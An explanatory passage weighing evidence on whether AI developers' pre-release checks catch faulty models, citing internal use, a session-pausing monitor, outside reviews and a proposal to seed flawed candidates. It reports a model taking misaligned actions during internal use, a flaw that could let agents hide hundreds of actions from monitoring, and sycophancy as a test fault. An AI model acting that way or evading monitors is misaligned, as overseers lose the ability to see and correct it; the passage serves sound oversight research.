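The evidence is mixed and comes mostly from individual cases. The GPT‑4o update went through several checks and still reached the public. By contrast, Meta's week-long test of version 12 of its characters revealed a fault that its reward model had missed. OpenAI's tests stopped GPT‑6.1 Astra, though nobody knows how much harm that model would have done.

Employees' use of a model can reveal faults before the public encounters them. OpenAI, in its account of safety in models built for long tasks, describes a model that took misaligned actions during internal use. The company built a monitor that could pause a session, then replayed some of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. The replay is useful evidence about known faults, but a monitor designed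 after an incident should do well when tested on that incident.

Outside reviewers have found weaknesses that internal controls missed. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, discovered a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Their review supports allowing outside reviewers to examine systems and to return to check the fixes.

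A developer could test its approval procedure more directly by secretly preparing some candidate models with known problems, such as a slight tendency to agree with false claims, and sending them through the normal review alongside sound ones. If reviewers stopped 16 of 20 faulty candidates, the detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 94%. The developer could also measure how often the same reviewers block sound candidates.
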